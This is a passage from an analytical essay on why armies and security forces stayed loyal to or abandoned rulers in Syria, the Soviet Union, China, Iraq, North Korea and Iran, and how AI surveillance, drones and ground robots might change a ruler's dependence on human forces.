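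Aleppo, Syria's second city, fell within two days. The rebels took Hama on 5 December and Homs on 7 December, according to a timeline from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). On 8 December they entered Damascus and Assad fled to Russia. New Lines Magazine estimates that 20,000 to 30,000 attackers faced at least 60,000 government troops.

Assad tried to buy back his army's loyalty. Enab Baladi's *Al-Assad raises soldiers’ salaries by 50%* (2024) reported that he raised military salaries by 50% on 4 December. The New Arab's *Assad raises army salaries as rebels call on Alawis to defect* (2024) notes that conscripts got nothing. For a soldier on $40 a month, the rise was worth $20. The same day, the rebels announced that defectors in Aleppo could apply for temporary identity cards.

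### Pay and the other causes of Syria's collapse

Poor pay alone does not explain why the Syrian army collapsed when it did. In February 2020, when their pay was already low, government troops spent eight days under Turkish artillery and air strikes, largely without Russian fire support. More than 400 of them died, but their lines mostly held, according to Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army*.

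By late 2024 most of the allies who had fought alongside the Syrian army had gone. Russia was at war in Ukraine, and its officers had left the northwestern front. Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group, withdrew most of its fighters in October because of its war with Israel. Iranian officers had run much of the Syrian army's command system, and many left in spring 2024 after Israeli air strikes. The army had also discharged nearly 25,000 reservists since the start of 2023. Rebels had killed nearly 800 senior officers in the first three years of the civil war, so Syrian commanders later began staying behind the lines, as Russian advisers had told them to. When the attack came, small units on the front had nobody to coordinate them.

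The rebels had also become stronger. They had a single command and large numbers of small drones, though Syrian officers disagree about how much the drones mattered. One said the drones "burned us down", while another said his men were shooting them down with rifles.

The loss of allies explains the missing commanders better than it explains the missing soldiers. Years of poverty and bribery had left outposts with a third of their men. But pay is a weaker explanation for what happened around Damascus, where Assad's best-trained and most loyal units did not fight for him. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, suggests that senior commanders gave up because they saw that Assad could no longer obtain foreign military or financial support.

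Foreign fighters had allowed Assad to survive with an army he hardly paid. Sayigh adds that Assad had broken an unspoken agreement with his fellow Alawites, who lost tens of thousands of men defending him while he let their living standards collapse. The National Interest's *Why Armies Crumble* estimates that about 80% of officers were Alawites, and argues that conscripts from other groups had little interest in dying for such a regime. By 2024 some high-ranking Alawites resented him too. Most likely, years of bad pay had emptied and demoralised the army, and the departure of its allies determined when it fell.

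Assad could perhaps have paid his soldiers more. An extra $200 a month for each of the 130,000 personnel the army had in 2020 would have cost about $310 million a year, or a tenth of the 2024 budget. But officers might have stolen much of the increase, as they already stole wages and rations.

The whole regime fell with Bashar al-Assad. Sayigh argues that Syria's senior officers could not save their own position the way Egypt's did in 2011, because they had never acted independently of the Assad family. They also had few soldiers left to command by the time they might have tried.

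### The Soviet Union, 1990 and 1991

The Soviet government ran out of money because its fifteen republics stopped handing over taxes. They had begun to demand control of their own finances, and in the autumn of 1990 several followed Russia in keeping revenue that belonged to the central budget. That December, Russia's leader, Boris Yeltsin, cut Russia's planned contribution by 85%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Economy in Peril as Russia Slashes Funding* (1990). Russia had funded more than 55% of central spending, so the cut threatened nearly half of the budget. The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, warned that the government would soon be unable to pay soldiers and officials.

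Each Soviet republic gained by keeping its own taxes while others paid for the army and the currency, which Keller (1992) describes as free-riding in *Soviet Union and Republics*. In 1991 the republics passed on less than 40% of the revenue they owed the central government, and almost nothing after the failed hardline coup in Moscow that August. On 28 November the head of the State Bank said that the bank had enough money for a day or two, and that he would stop funding everything, including the army, from the following Monday unless parliament approved a loan (Interfax, *USSR State Bank only has enough money for a day or two*, 1991). The Soviet Union dissolved in December.

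Here the loss of coercive power helped cause the bankruptcy and may also have resulted from it. Keller doubts that the centre could have forced the republics to pay even before the coup attempt, and after it failed they had still less to fear. Nagy-Mohacsi and Blejer (2022) consider it unprecedented for the core of an empire, in this case Russia, to side with the outlying territories. An army of obedient machines might have let Moscow seize the republics' tax offices, but someone would have had to order it, and Gorbachev was reluctant to use force on that scale. If each republic had controlled the machines on its own territory, automation might have made the break-up easier.

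### The same shortfall with soldiers and with machines

This illustration uses invented numbers. Two rulers each have a revenue of 100 and spend 40 on their armed forces and 60 on everything else. One has an army of soldiers, which costs 30 in pay and 10 in food, fuel and ammunition. The other has an army of machines, which costs 30 in power, parts and imported components and 10 in pay for technicians. Both revenues then fall to 50. Each ruler cuts other spending to 25, which leaves 25 for a force that costs 40.

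| Bill | Cost | Can the ruler put it off? | What fails if he does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soldiers:** pay | 30 | Yes, often for months | Attendance, then willingness to fight |
| Food, fuel and ammunition | 10 | Only while stocks last | The army's ability to move and fight |
| **Machines:** power | 5 | Only if the supplier will wait | All machines without stored fuel or charge, within hours or days |
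| Parts and imported components | 25 | Only while stocks last | Individual machines, as they wear out |
| Technicians' pay | 10 | Briefly | Repairs, and perhaps the technicians' loyalty |

After buying food, fuel and ammunition, the ruler with soldiers has 15 left for wages, so he pays them half of what he owes. Soldiers who accept this are in effect lending him the other half. He can hide the cut by printing money, or let officers live on bribes. Soldiers first stop turning up for duty, and he may not notice. If the army is then attacked, it may hold together or desert within days, because each soldier's decision to stay depends on what the others do.

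The ruler with machines pays his technicians in full, since he has few of them and would struggle to replace them. That leaves 15 for supplies that cost 30. He can order a state power company to provide electricity on credit, but a foreign manufacturer will probably want payment in advance, in a currency he can't print. At first he uses his stocks. As they run out, machines break down, starting with those he uses most, and he strips some of them to repair others. In the long run he can keep about half the force working.

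A ruler left with half his machines would know how many he had, and they could be enough to hold the capital. If he had human soldiers and put them on half pay, he might keep the whole army or lose all of it. Automation would therefore tend to turn a sudden collapse into a gradual decline, giving him more time to find money.

The decline could still be sudden if every machine needed the same imported component and the stock ran out. Badly paid people could also disable a partly automated force. A former Syrian logistics soldier told Reuters that he had seen officers steal and sell generators and fuel. If human guards stole the generators and fuel that an army of machines ran on, the machines would stop, however reliably they followed orders. A national power shortage might matter less. Syria's electricity output fell from nearly 49,000 gigawatt-hours before the war to 12,900 in 2023, according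 to Syria in Figures (2025), but in such a shortage a ruler could supply his security forces before households.

Machines would have been less useful against the bargaining that brought down France's absolute monarchy. They might have let Louis collect the land tax by force, or refuse to repay French creditors without fearing a revolt. But they could not have made anyone lend him money while he waited for the tax to come in, and they would not have reduced the interest he owed, which was about twice what he spent on the armed forces.

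### A state whose machines earn its revenue

Taxpayers would lose their power over the ruler if machines also produced the state's income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that taxes the output of AI systems will have less reason to invest in its people's skills and productivity. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to states that depend on oil revenue, and warns that the government would lose its incentive to look after its citizens. The comparison is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose rulers spend heavily on their citizens, perhaps because they still need those citizens to obey.

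Much would depend on who owned the productive machines. If a few companies did, the ruler would have a handful of very large taxpayers, who could move assets abroad or demand concessions as the French notables did. He could avoid this by owning the machines himself. If he had no debts and no private taxpayers, he would not need to bargain with anyone, and a strike or a tax revolt could not bankrupt him.

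A ruler with automated forces could still become too poor to keep them running. His machines would need energy, raw materials and replacements, and he would have to import whatever he could not make at home and pay for it with exports that foreigners were willing to take. Every machine guarding a street would be unavailable for work in a mine or factory. If he lost half of his power stations in a war, his real income could fall by half even if no taxpayer or creditor acted against him. He would then have to divide the remaining electricity between his automated police and the factories that made their spare parts.

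## Case histories of regimes that survived disaster

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed many times more people than Russia had lost in the First World War by the time the tsar fell, yet Mao Zedong stayed in power until his death in 1976. Saddam Hussein in 1991 and Kim Jong Il in the 1990s also kept power through catastrophes, as Iran's rulers have since 2025. In each case the core of the security forces kept obeying, although its members could have refused. These cases are therefore the closest thing we have to a historical test of what a ruler gains from forces that will not desert him.

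### China, 1959 to 1961

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. Officials merged farms into huge communes, sent millions of peasants to building sites and small steel furnaces, and reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state then took a share of the grain based on the inflated reports. Grain output fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 143.5 million in 1960, and China still exported some four million tonnes in 1959.

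Demographers estimate the death toll by comparing recorded deaths with those expected in normal years, so their results depend on how many deaths they think officials failed to register. Uncorrected official Chinese statistics imply about 15 million extra deaths. Basil Ashton and colleagues corrected them in 1984 and arrived at 30 million. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million in *Tombstone*. The historian Frank Dikötter used provincial party archives to estimate at least 45 million, but critics think he assumed too low a normal death rate. These estimates range from about 2% to 7% of a population of about 650 million.

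Mao was in most danger at a meeting of party leaders in the mountain resort of Lushan in July 1959. The defence minister, Marshal Peng Dehuai, had seen hungry villages in his home province and wrote Mao a private letter criticising the campaign. Mao circulated the letter and treated it as an attack. He told the meeting that if the army followed Peng, he would go to the countryside and raise another. Peng did not try to use his troops, and the other leaders voted to condemn him. Lin Biao, a marshal loyal to Mao, took over the ministry. The party then punished more than three million officials and members as Peng's supposed sympathisers. The rest learned to keep collecting grain, and the worst year of the famine followed.

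Peasants raided granaries and rebelled in some districts, but they never threatened a large city. In Xinyang, a prefecture where about a million of eight million people died, police and militia blocked the roads to stop the starving from leaving, and the post office held back thousands of letters describing conditions. Soldiers did hear about the famine. A secret army bulletin from 1961, which Tibetan rebels captured, discussed how deaths in soldiers' families affected morale, but the army stayed obedient.

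Mao's colleagues forced a change of policy without removing him. The government began importing grain in 1961 and let peasants farm small private plots. At a conference of 7,000 officials in early 1962, the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, blamed the Great Leap famine mostly on human error. Mao criticised himself and left economic management to others, while Lin Biao defended him. Four years later Mao used the army's support to purge Liu, who died in custody in 1969.

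The Great Leap Forward famine was hidden, unlike the Russian bread shortage of 1917, because it killed mainly peasants while the government gave priority to feeding Beijing and other large cities. In Kuran's terms, few people could learn how many others shared their anger, and the angriest lived far from anyone with power.

### Iraq in March 1991

Iraq's defeat was impossible to hide. The American-led coalition bombed Saddam's army for more than five weeks and then drove it out of Kuwait in four days of ground fighting. Most estimates of Iraqi military deaths fall between 20,000 and 35,000. On 15 February, President George H. W. Bush had urged Iraq's army and people to force Saddam from power.

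The revolt began around 1 March among soldiers retreating through Basra, in the Shia south. One of them reportedly fired a tank shell at a portrait of Saddam. Crowds and deserters took over city after city, killing officials of the ruling Baath Party and members of the security services. Kurdish parties rebelled in the north a few days later. At the height of the revolt, the government had lost control of much or all of 14 of Iraq's 18 provinces.

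The danger was probably greatest around 20 March, when Kurdish fighters captured the oil city of Kirkuk while the army was still suppressing the revolt in the south. General Wafiq al-Samarrai, a senior intelligence officer who later defected, said the army was by then down to 270,000 rifle bullets, enough for two more days. He had reasons to exaggerate how close Saddam had come to falling, but if he was right, the regime nearly lost because its loyal troops were running out of ammunition.

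Those troops were mainly the Republican Guard. Much of the Guard had escaped the coalition with its tanks, and it stayed together while many regular units dissolved. It shelled and retook Basra and the shrine cities of Karbala and Najaf, then moved north and recaptured Kirkuk at the end of March. The coalition had allowed Iraq to fly helicopters after the ceasefire, and the government used them to fire on rebels. Nobody counted the dead, and estimates run from a few tens of thousands to more than 100,000. Well over a million Kurds fled towards Turkey and Iran.

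Bush did not send troops to help the rebels. His administration had hoped for a coup by Iraqi officers and feared that a successful revolt would break up the country or strengthen Iran. The revolt may have made a coup less likely, since Sunni Arab officers who blamed Saddam for the defeat now had to consider what Shia and Kurdish rebels would do to them. Western forces protected a zone for returning Kurds, and that autumn Saddam pulled his army out of much of the north. He ruled the rest of Iraq under sanctions until the invasion of 2003.

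### North Korea in the 1990s

North Korea lost cheap Soviet fuel and fertiliser when the Soviet Union collapsed, and its collective farms could not grow enough food without them. Its leaders were slow to import food or ask for help. Floods in 1995 turned a severe shortage into a famine that lasted until about 1998.

Estimates of the deaths differ even more widely than for China:

| Source of the estimate | Deaths |
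|---|---|
| North Korean government, 2001 | 220,000 |
| Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek, from census data, 2012 | 240,000 to 420,000 |
| Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West, from demographic models, 2001 | 600,000 to 1 million |
| Good Friends, a South Korean aid group, from interviews with refugees | 3 million or more |

The highest figure is probably too high. Most refugees came from the north-east, which suffered most, so projecting their families' losses onto the whole country exaggerates the total. In *Famine in North Korea* (2007), Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland accept 600,000 to a million deaths, or 3% to 5% of the population. The later census work suggests fewer.

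The country's founder, Kim Il Sung, died in July 1994, and his son Kim Jong Il had to establish himself as ruler during the famine. The most serious reported threat came in 1995 from the army's VI Corps, based in the north-east. Kim dissolved the corps and purged its officers. Some defectors say the officers were planning a coup, and others say they were purged for smuggling and stealing, so it is unclear how close the regime came to a mutiny.

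Kim gave the army first claim on food and political status under his *songun* ("military first") policy. Ordinary soldiers still went hungry and robbed farms, but the elite in the capital and the units guarding it ate better. The police executed people in public for stealing grain or copper wire. Refugees describe troops with tanks putting down a protest at a steelworks in Songnim in 1998. Most hungry people traded, foraged or crossed into China instead of protesting.

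South Korea, the United States, Japan and China helped Kim pay for this by sending food. Haggard and Noland found that Kim's government cut its commercial food imports as aid arrived, which left it more foreign currency for other things. In *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (2010), Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind list such aid among the regime's tools of control, along with privileges for the elite, indoctrination and several security agencies that watch one another.

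### Iran, June 2025 to January 2026

Iran is a less clear case of a ruler's blunder, because its rulers did not start the wars that have damaged the country. But they had chosen to enrich uranium in defiance of the United States and Israel, and their economic policies had left Iranians poorer before the wars began.

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025 and killed the heads of Iran's armed forces and of the Revolutionary Guards, the separate military force that protects the regime. Supreme leader Ali Khamenei named their replacements within a day or so. American aircraft bombed Fordow and two other nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) interprets Iran's limited retaliation, which many took for weakness, as an effort to preserve its options while studying enemy defences.

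The domestic crisis began on 28 December 2025, when merchants in Tehran closed their shops over inflation and the falling currency. According to the UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), protests spread to about 200 towns and cities in all 31 provinces, the largest wave since the 1979 revolution. Crowds soon called for the end of the regime. The protests peaked on 8 January, when the government cut off the internet and telephones. Nine days later, connectivity was still about 2% of normal.

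Security forces attacked the crowds with batons and firearms, and by 14 January the protests had almost stopped. The government put the death toll at 3,117 (De Ruiter, 2026, *Iran offers first government-issued death toll from security crackdown on protesters*). By 28 January the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths, 5,858 of them protesters, and was investigating 17,091 more. Some press estimates exceed 30,000 (Salari, 2026, *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim*). The range cannot be narrowed much because the communications blackout hid the killings. The state used machines to cut communications and jam satellite terminals, but it still relied on men to shoot the protesters.

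### Iran since the killing of Khamenei

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei. President Trump called on the Revolutionary Guards to lay down their weapons and on Iranians to take over their government. The bombing seemed designed to help them do it. *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands* (Asadzade, 2026) lists buildings of the Guards, the police and the Basij (the Guards' volunteer militia) among the targets. Israel later struck security men at neighbourhood checkpoints.

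The days after Khamenei's death were probably the regime's most dangerous, because nobody held the post that commanded the armed forces. The Basij mobilised in cities across the country and supporters held daily rallies. Asadzade, writing in March, found no credible reports of significant defections from the Guards or the military leadership and no significant anti-government demonstrations. On 8 March a body of senior clerics elected Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. The Guards reportedly pressured the clerics and forced a quick vote, according to Just Security's *The Entrenchment of Iran's Security State*.

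The armed forces kept fighting without a supreme leader. President Masoud Pezeshkian, who does not command them, apologised to neighbouring countries for Iranian strikes and said the forces had been acting on their own. The Guards criticised him publicly, and he withdrew the apology. Izadi (2026), in *The War with Iran Made the IRGC Stronger*, sees the episode as a sign that civilian control was breaking down. The officers who had saved the regime were also gaining power within it.

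The first phase of the war lasted forty days, and the United States then blockaded Iran's ports. Fighting resumed in July, and that month Chatham House judged that the Iranian state still had the cohesion, security forces and elite discipline to survive. It was less clear who led the state. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making decisions together, and Hafezi and McDowall noted that Mojtaba Khamenei had not sent even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies.

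By December his position looked stronger, although the strike that killed his father had injured him and he had still not appeared in public. He rules through written messages and deputies, Azizi reports. In August he put Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards in the 1980s, in charge of the Supreme National Security Council. Rezaei says the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, will stay closed until Washington accepts seven conditions, including an end to the blockade. American officials say its shipping lanes are safe and open, and on 4 December Trump told an interviewer that renewed Israeli strikes would make sense, according to Inquisitr's *Iran says all 7 of its conditions must be met* (2026).

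The economy is much worse than when the merchants closed their shops. The dollar passed 3 million rials on the open market on 29 November, against an official rate of about 1.96 million (Xinhua, *Iran's currency hits record low*, 2026). Annual inflation has reached 91%, and food prices have more than doubled in a year (the Russian newspaper Век, *Иран*, 2026). Families told Hafezi they were struggling to afford food, housing, healthcare and education (*Iranians cut essentials and put dreams on hold as war-hit economy bites*, 2026).

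Officials fear another revolt. ABC News' *War-weary Iranians face cuts in electricity, heating gas and even bread* (2026) describes power cuts in Tehran three times a week and warnings of gas shortages in at least 11 provinces. Truck drivers have threatened to stop work, and a spokesman for the Guards accused the United States of planning unrest for the anniversary of the January protests. So far the scattered protests have been about wages, not politics. Iran's security forces have withstood mass protest, bombing and the death of their leader, but they have only begun to face the kind of prolonged poverty that wore down Syria's army before 2024.

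### Why these security forces stayed loyal

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way offer the most ambitious explanation in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022). They studied 20 autocracies since 1900 that came from social revolutions and found that 71% lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19% of other autocracies. They attribute this durability to the wars that follow when revolutionaries try to transform society quickly and provoke enemies at home and abroad. Some regimes lose these wars and collapse early. The survivors are left with a ruling elite that sees division as fatal, an army that the revolutionaries built themselves, and no landowners, churches or rival parties strong enough to organise opposition.

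Other explanations apply to a wider range of regimes. A ruler can build parallel forces, so that plotters in one would have to fight another. Soldiers may believe in the regime's ideology. Those who have killed for it may expect punishment if it falls. Soldiers may also fear that its fall would harm their families, religious group or country, whatever they have done themselves. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits the four cases.

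| Explanation | China | Iraq | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin in violent revolution | Strong | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| Parallel forces | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Ideology | Strong among leaders | Weak | Unclear | Strong in the Guards' core |
| Shared guilt | Mostly local officials | Strong | Plausible | Strong since January 2026 |
| Fear of what follows | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong |

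Levitsky and Way's theory fits China best. The leaders at Lushan had fought together for decades, and Peng, the man best placed to lead a coup, wrote a letter instead of attempting one. Their party had also destroyed the landlords and rival parties who might have organised the peasants. The theory also fits Iran, where the Guards grew into a large army during the 1980s war with Iraq, and the regime turned to their commander from that war in 2026. But most of the men who fired on crowds in January are too young to remember the revolution or the war, so a shared struggle cannot be the whole reason they obeyed.

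Iraq is a counterexample to any claim that a regime needs a violent founding to survive. The Baath Party took power in a coup in 1968, and Saddam later killed many of his own colleagues. North Korea falls in between, because the Soviet army installed Kim Il Sung, a former guerrilla, but the Korean War then gave his regime a violent founding. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a movement may win its founding war through discipline it already had, and the same discipline may then keep it in power.

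Parallel forces clearly mattered in Iraq, where regular soldiers started the revolt and the Republican Guard ended it. They mattered less in China, where party officials supervised one main army. In Iran, both the regular army and the Revolutionary Guards stayed loyal in March. A second force also needs its own reasons to fight, and Assad's best units did not fight for him in 2024.

Ideology is hard to test because people in a dictatorship have reason to profess it. A foreign attack may produce a different kind of loyalty. Izadi surveyed 2,667 Iranians in 2024, some before Iran's first direct missile attack on Israel that April and some after. Support for a political role for the Guards was about 35 percentage points higher in the later interviews. Some respondents may have become more cautious rather than more supportive, and the confrontation was far smaller than the present war. Still,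 Asadzade describes a woman who had been beaten by security forces at earlier protests but attended a pro-government rally because she feared that a defeated Iran would be occupied or partitioned. This kind of loyalty may not last once the danger passes.

Shared guilt does not always bind soldiers to a ruler. The soldiers of the Volynsky regiment had fired on crowds in Petrograd the day before they mutinied. In Iraq, guilt and fear are hard to separate, since the Republican Guard's officers had served a brutal regime and also belonged disproportionately to the Sunni Arab minority. But the two halves of the Iraqi revolt make an unusually good comparison. In the south, the Guard fought rebels who had killed Baath officials. In the north, Kurdish parties offered an amnesty to the tens of thousands of Kurdish militiamen whom Saddam paid to fight for him, and most of them changed sides within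 days. These militiamen had fought other Kurds, so they shared the regime's guilt. A credible promise of safety apparently mattered more to them than that guilt, although sharing a nationality with the rebels may also have influenced them.

North Korea's elite had recent examples of what might follow a collapse. Romanian soldiers shot their country's Communist ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, on Christmas Day 1989. The next year, West Germany absorbed East Germany and dismissed most of its senior officers. North Korean officials could expect the same or worse from South Korea.

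Fear holds a force together only while its members think the ruler can win. Saddam's Republican Guard faced rebels with few heavy weapons and no air support. Iranian police in January faced mostly unarmed crowds. Syrian commanders in 2024 had at least as much to fear from defeat as Saddam's officers did, but they gave up once their foreign allies had gone. The four regimes that survived also kept feeding or paying the people they needed most.

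### How machines would change these cases

In all four cases, the ruler's human forces did what he would have wanted machines to do, so automating them would probably not have changed who won. Automation would mainly extend the same protection to rulers who lack a loyal core, such as Nicholas II in 1917. Since regimes have already outlasted enormous mistakes with human forces, the claim that they can do so does not depend on machines gaining any new capability.

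Automation would reduce the concessions a ruler has to make for this protection. Kim had to feed his army before other people. Mojtaba Khamenei owes his position largely to the Guards, who have pushed the elected president aside. A ruler would not have to give obedient machines influence, though he might have to give it to the people who maintained them.

Human colleagues also limited the damage. Mao survived the famine, but Liu Shaoqi and other leaders ended the policies that caused it. If software had replaced the officials who imported grain and restored private plots, Mao could have continued the Great Leap for longer, and more people would have died. In Iran, officers and clerics took over when Khamenei was killed. Machines programmed to obey only him could not have done this.

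An automated force would lack the motives that kept these forces loyal. A machine has no family to protect and no trial to fear, so its obedience depends on its design and on the people who control it. Those people might be less committed than the men they replaced. A programmer who had never fired a rifle could more easily expect a pardon from a new government than a Republican Guard officer who had shelled Karbala. Rebels or foreign states could also make the programmer the kind of offer that won over the Kurdish militias.

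We also can't use these four regimes to estimate how often rulers survive disasters, because we chose them for having survived. In the disasters they survived, none of them had to fight an army that was trying to occupy the capital. Nobody invaded China or North Korea during their famines, and the attacks on Iran have come mainly from the air, with a blockade at sea. In 1991 the coalition stopped in southern Iraq, a few hundred kilometres from Baghdad. When American troops advanced on the city in 2003, the Republican Guard could not keep Saddam in power.

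## What automated forces do today and what they need to keep running

Every force that saved a ruler in 1991, the 1990s or 2026 was made up of people, and as of December 2026 no government has machines that could do the same job. Machines make almost no arrests, though they now do much of the surveillance in the most closely policed autocracies. In the war in Ukraine they also do much of the killing, usually with a person at the controls.

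### Machines that watch and people who arrest

AI has made it cheap to search through what a whole population writes, spends and does. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein and Shreya Joshi describe software agents that go through private messages, bank records, location data and drone footage far faster than human analysts could. Poorer governments can now afford to run the models too. The average country's score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025 on an index that covers censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation as well as surveillance.

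China has the largest AI-based public surveillance system. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber) reports that the country's city police increasingly sit in command centres watching screens, much as drone pilots do. But the system still relies on neighbourhood committees, party cadres and local police stations, according to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). The same paper notes that the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests, has counted more of them as surveillance has grown. Better recording may explain some of the increase, and there might have been even more protests without the cameras.

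Jie Lian calls the gap between surveillance and enforcement the last-mile problem. After the 2022 protests, Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. The cameras also failed to keep crowds off the streets in January 2026. Jason Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and to foreign Shia militias that fought alongside its own men. Rulers have long used foreign gunmen to deal with the last-mile problem, because foreigners have no relatives in the crowd.

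A ruler might also narrow the gap by using the cameras to watch his own police and officials, as *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* predicts. That should deter an officer from shirking alone, but it would do less to stop a whole garrison from mutinying, as Petrograd's did in 1917, because somebody else would then have to punish 170,000 armed men.

Police robots do not yet replace officers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes semi-autonomous police robots as being at an early stage. Its examples include four-legged robots that can open doors and a 400-pound cone-shaped patrol robot that New York and about a dozen other American police departments have used. These machines mostly carry cameras and sensors, and officers still have to hold down and handcuff anyone who resists.

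### False alarms and missed threats

Surveillance also produces more suspects than the police can handle. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that scans a million people to find ten plotters. If it flags 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people flagged will be a plotter.

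The police can raise the threshold for flagging someone, but then they miss more plotters. The table extends the example with invented detection rates and the assumption that one officer needs two days to check each person.

| Threshold | Innocent people flagged | Plotters caught, out of ten | Time for 100 officers to check everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 10 | 200 days |
| Medium | 1,000 | 7 | 20 days |
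| High | 100 | 4 | 2 days |

With the low threshold, officers may take more than six months to reach some of the plotters' names. With the high one, they finish in two days but leave six plotters free. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and argue that governments swing between the two errors. Their main example is China's Health Code, a phone app that gave each person a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest over their deposits. After protests in many cities that November, the government abruptly dropped most of its pandemic controls. The case shows how an automated rule can anger people, but it is weaker evidence about software for finding plotters, because the Health Code was meant to find infections.

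Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that better AI will remove the dilemma, because real threats are so rare. They are too pessimistic about accuracy, since a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100. Their stronger argument is that people adapt. A plotter who leaves his phone at home and talks only in person may escape both tests for the same reason, so the tests are not independent.

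The dilemma also depends on who acts on the alarms. False alarms are a problem because officers have to check them and because the people they wrongly detain, and their families, may turn against the regime. A ruler with automated police might not care about either problem, so he could set the threshold low and lock up all 10,000.

Opponents become easier to find after a blunder. Suppose 50,000 of the million people are now ready to protest. The same software flags 49,500 of them and 9,500 others, so most of its alarms are correct, but the police have 59,000 people to deal with. Surveillance is therefore most useful against a small conspiracy or the first few protesters. Once a crowd has formed, the ruler needs enough men or machines to stop it.

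### How far armed force is automated

Ukraine and Russia use more armed machines than anyone has before. Ukraine's forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews. More than 500 Ukrainian companies made 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones that year. A pilot steers these small aircraft through video goggles, usually into a target.

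Ground robots have spread more recently. They completed 31,398 missions for Ukraine in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The great majority carried supplies through areas where drones destroy ordinary trucks. Others evacuated wounded soldiers, laid mines or attacked.

A few attacks have involved no soldiers on the ground. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes one that succeeded. A larger attempt near the town of Lyman failed when Russian drones defeated the robots. Russian sources counted 28 armed robots, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. But Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands, and Axe (2026),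 in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the next group might get through.

Most of these machines have a human operator, although software is taking over parts of the job. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard says software tracks targets, helps with navigation, and guides the final approach. The final guidance matters most because jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link just before impact. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, of which only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance. Such guidance spread widely to FPV drones in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war. Russia's Geran and Molniya drones have it too, a Ukrainian specialist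 told The Strategist, an Australian policy site.

In principle, Ukrainian operators can override these functions at any time, and CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that people still oversaw decisions to attack. There have been exceptions. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia computing module and readable target-recognition code in the wreckage. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed Ukrainian test around mid-2024 in which drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight.

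So software can already decide to fire, which the soldiers of the Volynsky regiment refused to do again in 1917. It cannot yet do most of the other work a mission requires, and УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from September, concludes that AI cannot fully replace the operator. One of Molloy's interviewees says a single FPV mission involves a pilot, a driver, an antenna technician, a specialist who prepares the warhead, and a commander. A longer flight may also need one crew to scout and another to fly a drone that relays the signal. Steckler, who commanded an American army company, adds in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that somebody has to switch on each FPV drone and that crews load larger drones onto catapults.

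Bigger aircraft need even more people. In 2011 the Los Angeles Times reported that the US Air Force needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. A crew of five can launch many FPV drones in a day, so each attack takes far fewer people.

Operators no longer have to be near the fighting. Since early 2026, Ukrainian operators have shot down Russian drones by remote control, and the defence minister said in April that they could do so from hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away. A ruler could use the same technology to keep his operators in a guarded building in the capital, where no crowd could appeal to them face to face, though they could still refuse an order.

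### What the machines use up

If his factories stopped, a ruler with a million small drones in store would use them up in five months at Ukraine's 2025 rate of use. Ground robots are also lost quickly in combat. Ukraine claims to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ones in 2026, or about 370 a month, and says this has forced Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs again. But *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022. The two counts may use different definitions of a hit, and both come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

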